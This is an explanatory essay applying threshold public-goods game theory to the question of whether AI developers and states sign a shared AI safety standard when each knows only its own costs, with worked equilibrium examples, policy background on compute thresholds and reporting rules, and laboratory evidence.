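# Whether enough labs and states join an AI safety standard when each knows only its own costs

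## What labs and states are asked to join, and why their costs are hidden

A shared AI safety standard is a set of safety practices that several developers or states agree to follow. Suppose that five companies, all training models near the limit of what is technically possible, receive the same draft standard, and that it works only if at least four of them sign. If two stayed out, customers and investors could move to those two, which would skip the tests the standard requires. Each company can roughly estimate what signing would cost it but doesn't know what it would cost the other four. A company that signs alone bears that cost without getting a working standard, but if it waits to see what the others do, they may be waiting too.

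Governments considering a treaty are in much the same position. Whether enough of them join depends on what members must do, what that costs each one, and what each believes about the others' costs.

The example resembles a real plan. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed it is working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, two of its main rivals. The plan's details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, and from later press reports. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays that the body would set rules for how developers test a model before release, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors earn certification. Nobody has yet said how it would punish a member that broke the rules.

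### What a member has to do

Most safety standards include some mix of evaluation, audit and security requirements. An evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what it promised. Security mostly means guarding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to run a copy.

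Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 show how specific the requests are. The six US technology companies that signed the White House Accord in September have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They promised only that they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. The Paris call for AI safety and security is an international declaration open to states and companies. Companies that sign it promise to permit some independent testing, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

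A compute reporting regime is a rule or agreement under which developers or data centres report large training runs to an authority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sorts the duties into four groups: notice to the government before a very large training run, an account of physical and computer security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. The fullest official version so far was US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It required developers to report current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how their models performed when testers attacked them. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

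### Compute thresholds

Such a regime needs a rule for what counts as large. Training a model takes an enormous number of elementary arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, and a compute threshold is the total above which a developer must report the run or the model. The threshold serves as a first filter because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes the objection that this is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. Belfield defends this crude measure on the grounds that developers can state their compute budget before training, when they often don't yet know what the model will be able to do.

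Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence of what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, test them against attack, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, under the Act's Article 55 as quoted in *GPAI models*. The Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, under a clause that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

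Executive Order 14110 set its general threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the European one, and a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would reach the general American threshold in just under twelve days and the European one in about 28 hours. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

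The American rule is no longer in force. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to turn it into quarterly reports covering the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the White House reported the revocation to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

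Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of cyber capability rather than compute. The order bars reading this part of it as a basis for mandatory licensing. The 10^26 figure remains in a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors were still revising in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

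The compute threshold determines whom a standard covers. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set it between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, lower than either law. By Belfield's figures, a threshold at the bottom of that range would have covered GPT-2, a text generator from 2019.

### What joining costs, and who can see it

The easiest cost to picture is compliance spending on staff, auditors' fees, computing time for tests and better security. Belfield expects it to be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. That seems plausible for companies of this size, but it is inferred from their size rather than measured. The cost also depends on how much a company already does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that of twelve published safety policies compared by METR, a research organisation that tests AI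 models, nine contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development. A common standard would therefore require more of some signatories than of others. Outsiders can read the policies but not the budgets for meeting the standard, and much of the testing is proprietary.

Companies that want a looser rule have a reason to overstate their compliance costs. The US debate over state AI laws offers an example, though it concerns a patchwork of laws rather than a shared standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on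 AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's president, Matt Schruers, has also argued that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses and could drive some services out of some states. He may be right, but a legislator has no way to tell how much of the argument is true and how much is bargaining. The same company may give a lower figure to investors or to customers who want to buy from a safe supplier.

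The cost of delay is harder for outsiders to judge because it depends on the release schedule, which companies guard closely. Thirty days of government access is a heavy burden if the model was ready to ship on day one, but no burden if engineers needed another six weeks anyway. Even then, the company can present the wait as a sacrifice. A company may also be tempted to understate the burden, since admitting that a month's delay would hurt reveals to rivals that a launch is near.

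A company can't prove how much revealing its secrets would hurt it without revealing them. A report on training plans might give away a new method, or might contain nothing that competitors hadn't guessed. Security reports can also show where a company's defences are weak. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. Executive Order 14409 tries to reduce the harm from disclosure by placing confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements on the government's access. How much that reassures a company depends on what it has to hide and how much it trusts the officials, which outsiders can't see. A company can therefore easily exaggerate the harm. It might also understate the harm to look transparent, or to avoid hinting that it has found something valuable.

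Members may also lose their advantage over rivals. A member that tests for longer or holds back a feature may lose customers to a company that does neither, and Anterola and colleagues argue that one company's weaker trigger conditions put pressure on the others to match them. The size of the loss depends on the member's plans, its lead and its customers' patience. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies leave all this vague partly because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A company may exaggerate the loss to win an exemption, or play it down because admitting that a short pause would be ruinous would reveal how small its lead is.

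For governments, the largest cost may be domestic political support. A president or minister who joins a regime can lose support from industry, the legislature and their own officials. Some of this is visible to outsiders. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. It also finds that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Other political constraints are hidden. According to the account Stan relays, the three companies first wanted federal oversight for their standards body, but that plan stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A foreign government trying to estimate how hard it would be for the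 United States to join would have had little chance of knowing how much support the order had. Negotiators can take advantage of this secrecy by saying that their legislature will never accept a proposal, which is a good way to get softer terms whether or not it is true. A government trying to recruit others has the opposite motive and will talk up its support at home.

Companies' costs are also partly political. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that in the autumn of 2026 many AI leaders called for a government role, but it remained unclear how much oversight their companies would accept.

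### The game in plain words

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, each of the five developers is a *player*. A player's *private cost*, written c, is the sum of the costs above minus any private advantage of membership. A fact like this, which one player knows and the others can only guess at, is called the player's *type*.

Each player's guesses about the others' costs are called *beliefs*. In the simplest models, all players share the same belief, a *cost distribution* F, which gives the probability that a player's cost is below any given level. A *strategy* is a rule that specifies whether a player joins or stays out for every cost it might have, such as "Sign if it costs us less than $50 million."

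The *participation threshold*, q, is how many of the N candidates must join for the regime to work, here four out of five. The *value of success*, v, is what one player gains if the regime works.

Suppose each developer has a low cost with probability 0.8, independently of the rest, and signs exactly when its cost is low. On average four of the five will sign, which is just enough. The chance that at least four do so is 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2 + 0.8^5, or about 0.74. So the standard fails roughly one time in four even though every developer with a low cost was willing. (Independence is a simplification. A shortage of qualified auditors would raise all five costs together.)

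Whether low-cost developers would follow that rule depends on whether it forms an *equilibrium*. When players have incomplete information, a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player of any type could gain on average by switching alone. There can be more than one. "Nobody signs, whatever the cost" is an equilibrium here, since a single signature can't bring the total to four and only costs the signatory money. "Sign if the cost is low" may be another, depending on the size of that cost, v, and the chance that one signature raises the total from three to four.

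The incentive to join depends heavily on who gets v. If the standard makes a catastrophe less likely, everyone is safer, whether or not they sign. Economists call such a benefit a *public good*. Mengesha applies the idea to preparedness for AI failures, where the benefits spread across many while the costs fall on those who must slow down or invest. This predictably leads to *free riding*, which means staying out while enjoying the safety that others provide. Other benefits can be limited to members. Belfield would make access to advanced chips conditional on taking part, and Mengesha suggests that good disclosure could earn a company access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts.

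The table gives one player's payoff in each case, on the assumption that a member pays its cost whether or not enough others join.

| | Regime works | Regime fails |
|---|---|---|
| Member | v − c | −c |
| Non-member, benefit for all | v | 0 |
| Non-member, benefit for members only | 0 | 0 |

If the benefit goes to everyone, a developer that is certain the other four will sign gets v − c by signing and v by staying out, so it stays out however small its cost c is. If the benefit goes only to members, it gets v − c by signing and zero by staying out, so it signs whenever c is below v. Real regimes combine both kinds of benefit. The companies stress the shared kind. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem".

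### The danger and the strength of rivals

The players are also uncertain about things other than each other's costs, and those unknowns affect them differently. If one developer learned another's private cost, it would revise its forecast of whether the other will sign, but its own cost and gain from success would not change.

Each lab or state knows its own costs, but nobody knows the size of the danger. A company that saw a rival's worrying test results would change its view of v, and so of whether the standard is worth having. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a numerical floor for biological risk. For cybercrime, they use an estimate of global damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, before counting anything that AI adds. Better evaluations would help, but Scholefield and colleagues cite a warning from the UK's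 AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that evaluations cannot at present certify a system as safe. Uncertainty about the danger can also undermine cooperation. Mengesha points to laboratory games about climate change in which players had to pay enough, jointly, to avert a disaster. When they were unsure where the disaster point lay, cooperative investment collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

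The capability of rivals is a third case. As with a private cost, one player knows it and the others don't, but it also directly affects the others' payoffs. A developer that learns its competitor is a month behind rather than a year must raise its estimate of what it would lose from a three-month delay. The basic models of joining leave this out, since they treat v as known and only c as private.

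## When a single actor joins

We ignore rivalry and assume that a working standard is worth the same amount, v, to each of the five developers, whether or not that developer signs. Each developer decides whether to sign without seeing what the others do, and if it signs, it pays its cost even if the standard then fails.

### When everyone knows the costs

In the simplest version, everyone knows everyone's costs. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses a game in which each player contributes either a fixed amount or nothing, and everyone benefits if enough players contribute. Here, all five developers have the same known cost of 0.5, and v is 2. The units are $100 million, so signing costs each company $50 million and a working standard is worth $200 million to it. The standard works only if at least four sign.

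If exactly four sign, no company gains by changing its decision. Any signatory that withdrew would save 0.5 and lose 2, while the fifth company already gets 2 without signing. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that, in general, having exactly the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium. But any of the five companies could be the one that stays out, each would prefer to be, and nothing in the game determines which one it is. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to sign.

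If the five companies have no way to assign roles, it makes sense to look for equilibria in which they all behave alike. Suppose each signs with probability p. A company's signature changes the result only if exactly three of the other four sign. The company is then *pivotal*, which happens with probability 4 × p^3 × (1 − p). A company is willing to leave its decision to chance only if signing and staying out are equally good, so 2 times this probability must equal the cost of 0.5. The solutions are p = 0.5 and p ≈ 0.92. The standard works roughly 95% of the time when p is 0.92, but only 19% of the time when p is 0.5.

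There are two solutions because a company's chance of being pivotal first rises with p and then falls. One more signature makes no difference when too few companies sign or when enough others already have. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) shows where this chance peaks for any group. Here the peak is at p = 0.75, where a company is pivotal 42% of the time. If the common cost were above 0.84, signing would not be worthwhile at any p, and the only equilibrium in which all companies behave alike would be the one where nobody signs. But four companies would still sign willingly at a cost of 1 or even 1.5 if each knew that exactly three others would sign.

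Large groups make this worse. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that equilibria in which players randomise "disappear" as the number of players grows. In a treaty that is open to 100 states and needs 80 to take effect, one state's signature has at most about a 10% chance of being decisive if the others all sign with the same probability, whatever that probability is. Signing would then make sense only for a state that values a working treaty at least ten times as much as signing costs it.

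### The cutoff

Hidden costs give the probabilities a more natural reading than companies choosing at random. Suppose that each company's cost lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and that only the company knows the exact figure. Each can then follow a definite rule, such as signing if its cost is below 0.5084. About 92% of possible costs are below that threshold, so a company's rivals see a 92% chance that it will sign. Game theorists use the term "purification" for replacing random choices with small hidden differences in this way. Nöldeke and Peña point to a result of this kind by Kalandrakis for threshold games.

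Palfrey and Rosenthal (1988), in *Private incentives in social dilemmas*, solved the game for players who do not know precisely how altruistic the others are. Altruism, like an auditor's bill, can change the net cost of signing. If a company's staff take satisfaction in meeting the standard, its net cost is lower, and rivals can only guess by how much.

The rule for joining follows from a subtraction. Take one developer with cost c, and let the others follow whatever rules they like. If it signs, it pays c and gets v whenever at least q − 1 of the others sign. If it stays out, it pays nothing and gets v whenever at least q of the others sign. The two cases differ only when exactly q − 1 others sign, so the gain from signing is

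v × (chance that exactly q − 1 others sign) − c.

Whatever happens when the regime would work without this developer, or fail even with it, drops out.

The developer's own cost tells it nothing about the others' costs, because the model treats costs as independent. Its chance of being pivotal is therefore the same whether its own cost is high or low, and it signs whenever c is below one fixed number. That number is the *cost cutoff*, c*. If all developers use the same cutoff, each signs with probability F(c*), and the cutoff must satisfy

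c* = v × C(N−1, q−1) × F(c*)^(q−1) × (1 − F(c*))^(N−q).

C(N−1, q−1) is the number of ways to choose q − 1 signatories from the N − 1 other developers. The remaining factors give the chance that those sign and the rest do not. The cutoff appears on both sides because each developer's best cutoff depends on the one the others use. Once c* is known, the regime's chance of success is the chance that at least q of the N costs lie below it:

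S = sum over k from q to N of C(N, k) × F(c*)^k × (1 − F(c*))^(N−k).

Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2020), in *The Difficulty of Easy Projects*, state both formulas for any q and N.

### Five developers, four signatures

Now let each developer's cost be anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so that F(c) is simply c. Keep v at 2 and the participation threshold at four. The equation becomes

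c* = 8 × (c*)^3 × (1 − c*).

The equation's solutions between 0 and 1 are 0, 0.5 and about 0.809. A planner who could see every cost would have the four developers with the lowest costs join, as the last row of the table shows.

| Cutoff | Average number joining | Chance a given developer is pivotal | Regime works | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 25% | 19% | 1.25 |
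| 0.809 | 4.05 | 40% | 76% | 5.9 |
| Planner | 4 | n/a | 100% | 8.3 |

The regime is worth 2 to each of five developers, or 10 in total, and the combined cost to four members is never more than 4, so it is always well worth having. Yet even in the best of the three equilibria, it fails about one time in four. When it fails, the developers that signed bear their costs and get no benefit.

The solution at 0.5 is a *tipping point*, the level of expected participation below which joining falls to zero and above which it grows. Suppose developers expect each rival to sign with probability 0.55. The best cutoff against that expectation is 8 × 0.55^3 × 0.45, or 0.60. More developers are willing to sign than expected, so expectations rise towards 0.809. If developers instead expect 0.45, the best cutoff is only 0.40, and expectations fall until nobody signs. Nöldeke and Peña describe the same pattern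 in the game with known costs. Under the standard models of gradual adjustment, the highest solution and the zero solution are stable and the one between them is not.

The adjustment has to be gradual. If all five developers switched at once to the best cutoff against last month's turnout, their cutoffs would overshoot 0.809 and end up swinging between about 0.75 and 0.84. This happens because, at high turnout, each extra signature a developer expects makes its own less necessary.

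### Why a worthwhile regime fails

If costs can run high enough, no developer signs. In the example every cost is below 2, so any developer that knew it was pivotal would sign. If costs instead ranged from 0 to 3, a third of developers would refuse even then. If everyone with a cost below 2 signed, at least four of the five would do so only 46% of the time. Developers can't tell in advance whether enough others have costs that low, and the only solution to the cutoff equation is zero, so none of them signs. Zero is already the only solution when costs range from 0 to 1.2, even though the costs of four members would never total more than 4.8 and the regime would still be worth 10.

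Free riding explains most of the failures at the 0.809 cutoff. A developer whose cost is 0.9 would gain 2 from a working regime. But there is a 43% chance that all four of the others sign, in which case it isn't needed, and a 17% chance that two or fewer sign, in which case it can't help. Its signature makes the difference only 40% of the time, so its expected gain from signing is about 0.81. That is less than its cost, so it stays out.

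If each developer counted the benefit to all five companies (10) rather than only its own (2), while still seeing only its own cost, the best common cutoff would be about 0.97 and the regime would work more than 99% of the time. Hidden costs by themselves therefore barely reduce the chance of success here. Nearly all of the 24-point shortfall comes from developers ignoring how much their signing benefits the others.

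The zero solution is a different kind of failure, in which every developer stays out because it expects the others to stay out. This can happen even when every developer's costs are low, and no developer is free-riding on another's effort. Better information about costs would not help. A company could learn that all four rivals have costs near zero and still expect them to stay out, since they may expect the same of it.

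A group of developers that join for reasons of their own can break this expectation. A company that already meets the standard and wants a certificate to show its customers has a negative private cost. If the whole range of costs shifts down by 0.16, so that it runs from −0.16 to 0.84, 16% of developers sign whatever the others do. Even though four out of five must sign, this 16% is enough to eliminate both the zero solution and the tipping point. In the only remaining equilibrium, each developer signs with probability 0.86. With a shift of only 0.10, there is still an equilibrium in which about 11% of developers sign and the regime practically never works.

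### Unequal benefits and linked costs

Real developers don't all benefit equally from a standard, so a company signs if its cost divided by its own benefit is below its chance of being pivotal. A developer that thinks the danger is small therefore behaves just like one with high compliance costs, and an observer who sees a developer refuse can't tell which reason applies.

A known refusal can even help. Suppose everyone knows that one of the five gets nothing from the standard and will never sign, so the other four are all needed. If each of the four expects the rest to sign, each is certain to be pivotal and will sign at any cost up to 2, so the regime always works. With five possible members, it worked only 76% of the time. However, the tipping point rises from 0.5 to 0.71, so a group whose confidence in each other is between those two values would succeed with five candidates but fail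 with four.

The assumption that costs are independent is more doubtful, because the price of auditors, the supply of computing power and the mood of customers affect all developers at once. Suppose that half the time auditors are plentiful and every cost lies between 0 and 0.5, and half the time they are scarce and every cost lies between 0.5 and 1. Beforehand, each developer's cost is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but each developer can now infer from its own cost whether auditors are plentiful or scarce for everyone. When auditors are plentiful, 93% of developers sign in the best equilibrium and the regime works 95% of the time, but when they are scarce, no developer signs in any equilibrium. Overall, the regime works at best 48% of the time, compared with 76% when costs are independent.

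Linked costs also undermine the argument for a single cutoff. A company's chance of being pivotal now depends on its own cost, so a company that signs at one cost might not sign at every lower one. It would in the auditor example, but other cases need to be checked.

### Signing in turn

Simultaneous choice matters more than it seems. If the five developers instead announce final decisions one at a time, in a fixed order and in view of the others, the regime always succeeds. If the first refuses, the remaining four know that one more refusal would make the standard fail. The last of them will sign if the other three have, because the benefit of 2 exceeds any possible cost. The developer before it can predict this and will sign if the earlier two have, and the same reasoning applies to those two, so all four sign. The first developer can predict this as well, so it refuses and receives the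 benefit of 2 without bearing any cost.

The average total gain is then 8, close to the planner's 8.3. The companies that join are those that happened to come later, whatever their costs. The result also depends on a company's first refusal being final, and in practice it rarely is. A company that declines in March can sign in June, and its rivals know that, so they may wait as well.

*Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?* (Chang, 2020) studies binding contributions over several rounds when players hold private information and only contributors benefit. Players with the most to gain contribute early to draw in the others, but every equilibrium is still inefficient. The perfect result above therefore depends heavily on the assumption that each company's benefit is larger than any cost it might face.

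Riyanto and Roy (2017) tested timing in a laboratory threshold game, played repeatedly by groups of three who could not communicate. When all players had equal endowments, they took turns providing the benefit. They seldom did so when endowments were private, which makes sense because a player can't tell whether another refuses to take its turn out of greed or because it has a low endowment. However, letting players choose when to move limited the number of rounds in which they miscoordinated.

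### One large developer

If any four of five companies are enough for a standard to work, the companies are interchangeable. In practice, success may depend on *coverage*, the share of relevant AI development capacity that belongs to members, and one company may hold so much of that capacity that the standard is useless unless it joins. Suppose the standard works only if the large developer and at least three of the four small ones join. Each company still has a v of 2 and a cost between 0 and 1.

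In the best equilibrium, the large developer signs whatever its cost, and each small developer signs if its cost is below 0.79. The large developer is pivotal whenever at least three small developers sign. This happens about 80% of the time, so it would accept a cost of up to 1.6. The regime also works about 80% of the time, slightly more often than with five equal developers. The large developer can't free-ride on the others, and it bears the cost of signing every time.

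The outcome now depends on how likely the small developers think the large one is to sign. If they think that chance is below two thirds, none of them signs at any positive cost. Suppose the large developer's cost can range from 0 to 2, which seems realistic for a company with more customers and a bigger lead to protect. It would never lose by joining a regime it knew would work, but it would sometimes stay out when its cost was high. That possibility discourages the small developers from signing, and their absence discourages the large one further. Assuming, as before, that the small developers all use the same rule, the only equilibrium left is that nobody signs.

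A public signature by the large developer would change that. Once it has signed, the small developers' tipping point is an expected participation of 0.21 among themselves. When costs run from 0 to 1 and all five developers decide at once, the tipping point is about 0.51, and even that requires the large developer to sign with probability two thirds. Getting the largest company to commit first would therefore do more to start such a regime than getting any one of the small ones, provided the largest can't quietly withdraw afterwards.

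### Laboratory tests

*Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1991) reports an experiment in which players formed groups of three, and each held an endowment whose size only that player knew. If two of the three gave up their endowments, all three received a benefit. The endowment is the player's private cost of contributing, so the model predicts that players with small endowments contribute and players with large ones don't.

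Suppose, for illustration, that endowments are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 and the benefit is 1. (The experiment used different values.) A player is pivotal if exactly one of the other two contributes, so the cutoff solves c* = 2 × c* × (1 − c*), which gives 0.5. Players should contribute any endowment below 0.5 and keep any above it, and the group should succeed half the time. When players made one simultaneous choice without communicating, Palfrey and Rosenthal found that the data strongly supported the equilibrium model. Their result is probably the best single piece of evidence for the cutoff, though a group of three that needs two contributors is about the simplest version of the problem.

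*Testing game-theoretic models of free riding* (1991), Palfrey and Rosenthal's other test that year, gave a less clear result. It again used groups of three, with one token each and unequal payoffs, and required one, two or three contributors. With those payoffs, contributions should fall each time the requirement rises, if players follow the equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Instead, contributions rose when the requirement went from one to two, then fell when it went from two to three. Over repeated rounds, play moved slightly towards that equilibrium. Contributions can rise or fall in equilibria where players randomise, so the rise doesn't refute the theory as a whole, but it does show how little the theory predicts until somebody specifies the payoffs.

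Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, tested the cutoff rule in a game without a threshold. Sixty-four people played in groups of four. Each token a player kept was worth a private amount between 1 and 20, redrawn after each decision, and each token contributed paid a fixed amount to everyone in the group. A selfish player should contribute if the private value is below that fixed amount and keep the token if it is above. A simple statistical model based on the ratio of the private value to the fixed amount correctly predicted 83% of the decisions, so people respond to private costs roughly as a cutoff rule requires. But the right cutoff in this game doesn't depend on what anyone else does, so the experiment can't show whether people are good at judging when they are pivotal.

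Some of the remaining 17% is presumably error, which has misled researchers in this field before. If selfish players are predicted to give nothing, every mistake looks like generosity. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996) therefore modelled behaviour as a cutoff rule plus noise. They note, citing Palfrey and Rosenthal, that excess contributions are small or absent in experiments where players can give too much or too little by mistake, as in threshold games.

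An experiment that Dawes, Orbell, Simmons and colleagues published in 1986 is harder to attribute to noise. Seven people each had $5 to keep or contribute, and if enough contributed, everyone received $10. When three contributors were required, 51% gave, and when five were required, 64% did. These rates are far too high for purely selfish players. If everyone contributes with the same probability, the chance that one player's contribution decides the outcome is at most 33% under either requirement. Contributing $5 then returns at most about $3.30 on average, so the only equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike is for nobody to give. The players may have overestimated their chance of being decisive, or they may have liked contributing. Palfrey and Rosenthal argued in 1988 that their altruism model was consistent with existing data from games of this type.

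The same experiment also tested free riding directly. In one version, people who kept their $5 received only another $5 if the group succeeded, so they ended up with the same $10 as the contributors. Contributions rose to 86% when three contributors were required and 93% when five were required. Refunding contributors if the group failed raised contributions to only 61% and 65%, respectively. In this group, the temptation to let others pay reduced contributions more than the fear of paying in vain did. The same may not be true of AI developers, since the players knew exactly how much money success was worth.

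These tests don't determine which equilibrium a group will reach when there are several. In the five-developer example, the regime works 76% of the time in one equilibrium and never in another.

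## How many members and how strict a standard to require

In the five-developer example, the standard needs four signatures. Whoever drafts a standard has some say over that number and more say over how much the rules demand of each member. Less demanding rules improve a standard's chances, but, surprisingly, requiring fewer members often doesn't.

### Requiring more members

Dziuda and colleagues showed that, for ordinary cost distributions, a valuable project is more likely to succeed when it requires more contributors. A higher requirement makes success harder because more actors must be willing to contribute. But it also reduces free riding, because each actor has less reason to expect the others to succeed without its help, and this second effect is larger.

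The table uses the same five developers as before, with costs equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 means $100 million. It shows how often the standard works in the best equilibrium when success is worth $50 million, $200 million or $1 billion to each developer.

| Value of success (v) | 1 must sign | 2 must sign | 3 must sign | 4 must sign | All 5 must sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
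| 0.5 | 68% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 89% | 81% | 75% | 76% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 99.3% | 100% |

When v is 2 and three signatures are enough, a developer signs if its cost is below 0.64. If developers kept that cutoff after the requirement rose to four, the standard would succeed only 41% of the time. But a developer with a cost of 0.7, which used to rely on the others, is now more likely to be pivotal, so it signs. The cutoff rises to 0.81, and the chance of success is very slightly higher than when three signatures were enough. When all five must sign, nobody can free-ride, so in the best equilibrium every developer signs.

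When v is 0.5 the pattern reverses. Few developers would accept a high cost for the standard even if they were certain to be pivotal, so each extra signature required makes success less likely. In this example, every increase in the requirement raises the chance of success only once v reaches about 18, or eighteen times the highest possible cost.

Dziuda and colleagues prove the general theorem in an appendix. It compares regimes by their spare places, N − q, the number of candidates that can stay out without causing failure. If v is large enough, the regime with fewer spare places is more likely to succeed, provided that costs have an upper limit or that the chance of a very high cost eventually shrinks at least exponentially. If v is small enough, a regime that needs fewer members and has at least as many spare places is more likely to succeed. The proof for small v assumes that some actors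 would join for nothing. The table has no such actors, so several requirements can tie at zero.

When v is high enough that nearly every developer signs, raising it further cuts the chance of failure by a smaller proportion if the standard has more spare places. The most reluctant developer, with a cost of 1, is willing to sign only if its chance of being pivotal is about 1/v. With one spare place, a developer is pivotal when exactly one of the others stays out, so each developer's chance of staying out must shrink roughly in line with 1/v. The standard fails only if two or more stay out, so doubling v cuts the chance of failure to about a quarter of what it was. With four spare places, a developer is pivotal only when all four of the others stay out. Each developer's chance of staying out is therefore much higher, and doubling v cuts the chance of failure only to about 42% of what it was.

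A higher chance of success can still leave the group worse off, because more members have to bear the cost of joining. When v is 2, the average total gain to the five developers is 8.5 if one signature is enough, 5.9 if four are needed and 7.5 if all five are. So if a single company could deliver the whole benefit, requiring all five to sign would make success certain but lower the group's average gain.

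The table also shows only the best equilibrium. Whenever two or more must sign, "nobody joins" is also an equilibrium, and a higher requirement makes it harder to escape. With v at 2 and two signatures required, participation grows if developers expect even a small chance of others joining. That expected chance must exceed about 0.10 when three must sign, 0.50 when four must and 0.79 when all five must. Requiring unanimity therefore works perfectly if developers already trust each other, but badly otherwise.

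Dziuda and colleagues warn, based on their results, that government grants may make a valuable project less likely to succeed. For example, if a government built a shared testing centre that did part of the members' work, so that four signatures were enough instead of five, the best chance of success at v = 2 would fall from 100% to 76%. A grant that paid part of each member's own cost would instead leave the number of signatures required unchanged and have the same effect as a higher v.

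All of this assumes that outsiders share the benefit. If only members benefit, there is no free riding to remove, and raising the requirement makes joining less attractive.

### One developer that will never sign

The case for unanimity depends on every candidate having a cost below v. If one of the five would lose more by signing than a working standard is worth to it, a rule that requires all five will fail, but a rule that requires four can still work every time, as in the earlier case of a known refusal.

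Talking to the reluctant developer doesn't solve this. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups in which each member knows only its own cost. Members can report to an organisation, which then recommends who should act but can neither pay nor punish anyone. Under those conditions, no member whose cost exceeds v follows a recommendation to act, however the organisation chooses whom to ask.

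Usually nobody knows in advance whether such a developer exists. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of being unable to sign at all, perhaps because its board or government forbids it, and otherwise has a cost between 0 and 1 as before. The best equilibria now look like this.

| Value of success (v) | 1 must sign | 2 must sign | 3 must sign | 4 must sign | All 5 must sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
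| 2 | 88% | 79% | 70% | 65% | 59% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.5% | 91.9% | 59% |

Unanimity is now the worst choice in both rows. It requires that none of the five developers be a refuser, and the chance of that is 0.9^5, or 59%, however large v is. When v is 10, requiring three signatures is best because it allows for two refusers without encouraging too much free riding. When v is 2, unanimity beats a four-signature rule only if each developer's chance of being a refuser is below about 7%.

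This is an extreme form of an exception that Dziuda and colleagues identify. They consider cost distributions in which, for large enough x, the chance of a cost above x is β/x^α, where β and α are positive constants. If α is above 1, doubling x more than halves that chance, and their main result holds. If α is below 1, very high costs are so common that more spare places make success more likely, even when v is very large. The tail of the Cauchy distribution shrinks at the boundary rate, α = 1, and the average cost is infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

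A company can't lose more than it is worth, so its average cost is finite and the exception, taken literally, never applies to companies. But under the theorem, more demanding rules are only certain to do better once v is large enough, and v may never get that large compared with the cost to, say, a company whose largest investor would leave if it signed. Someone drafting a standard therefore needs to know how likely it is that some candidate's cost exceeds v.

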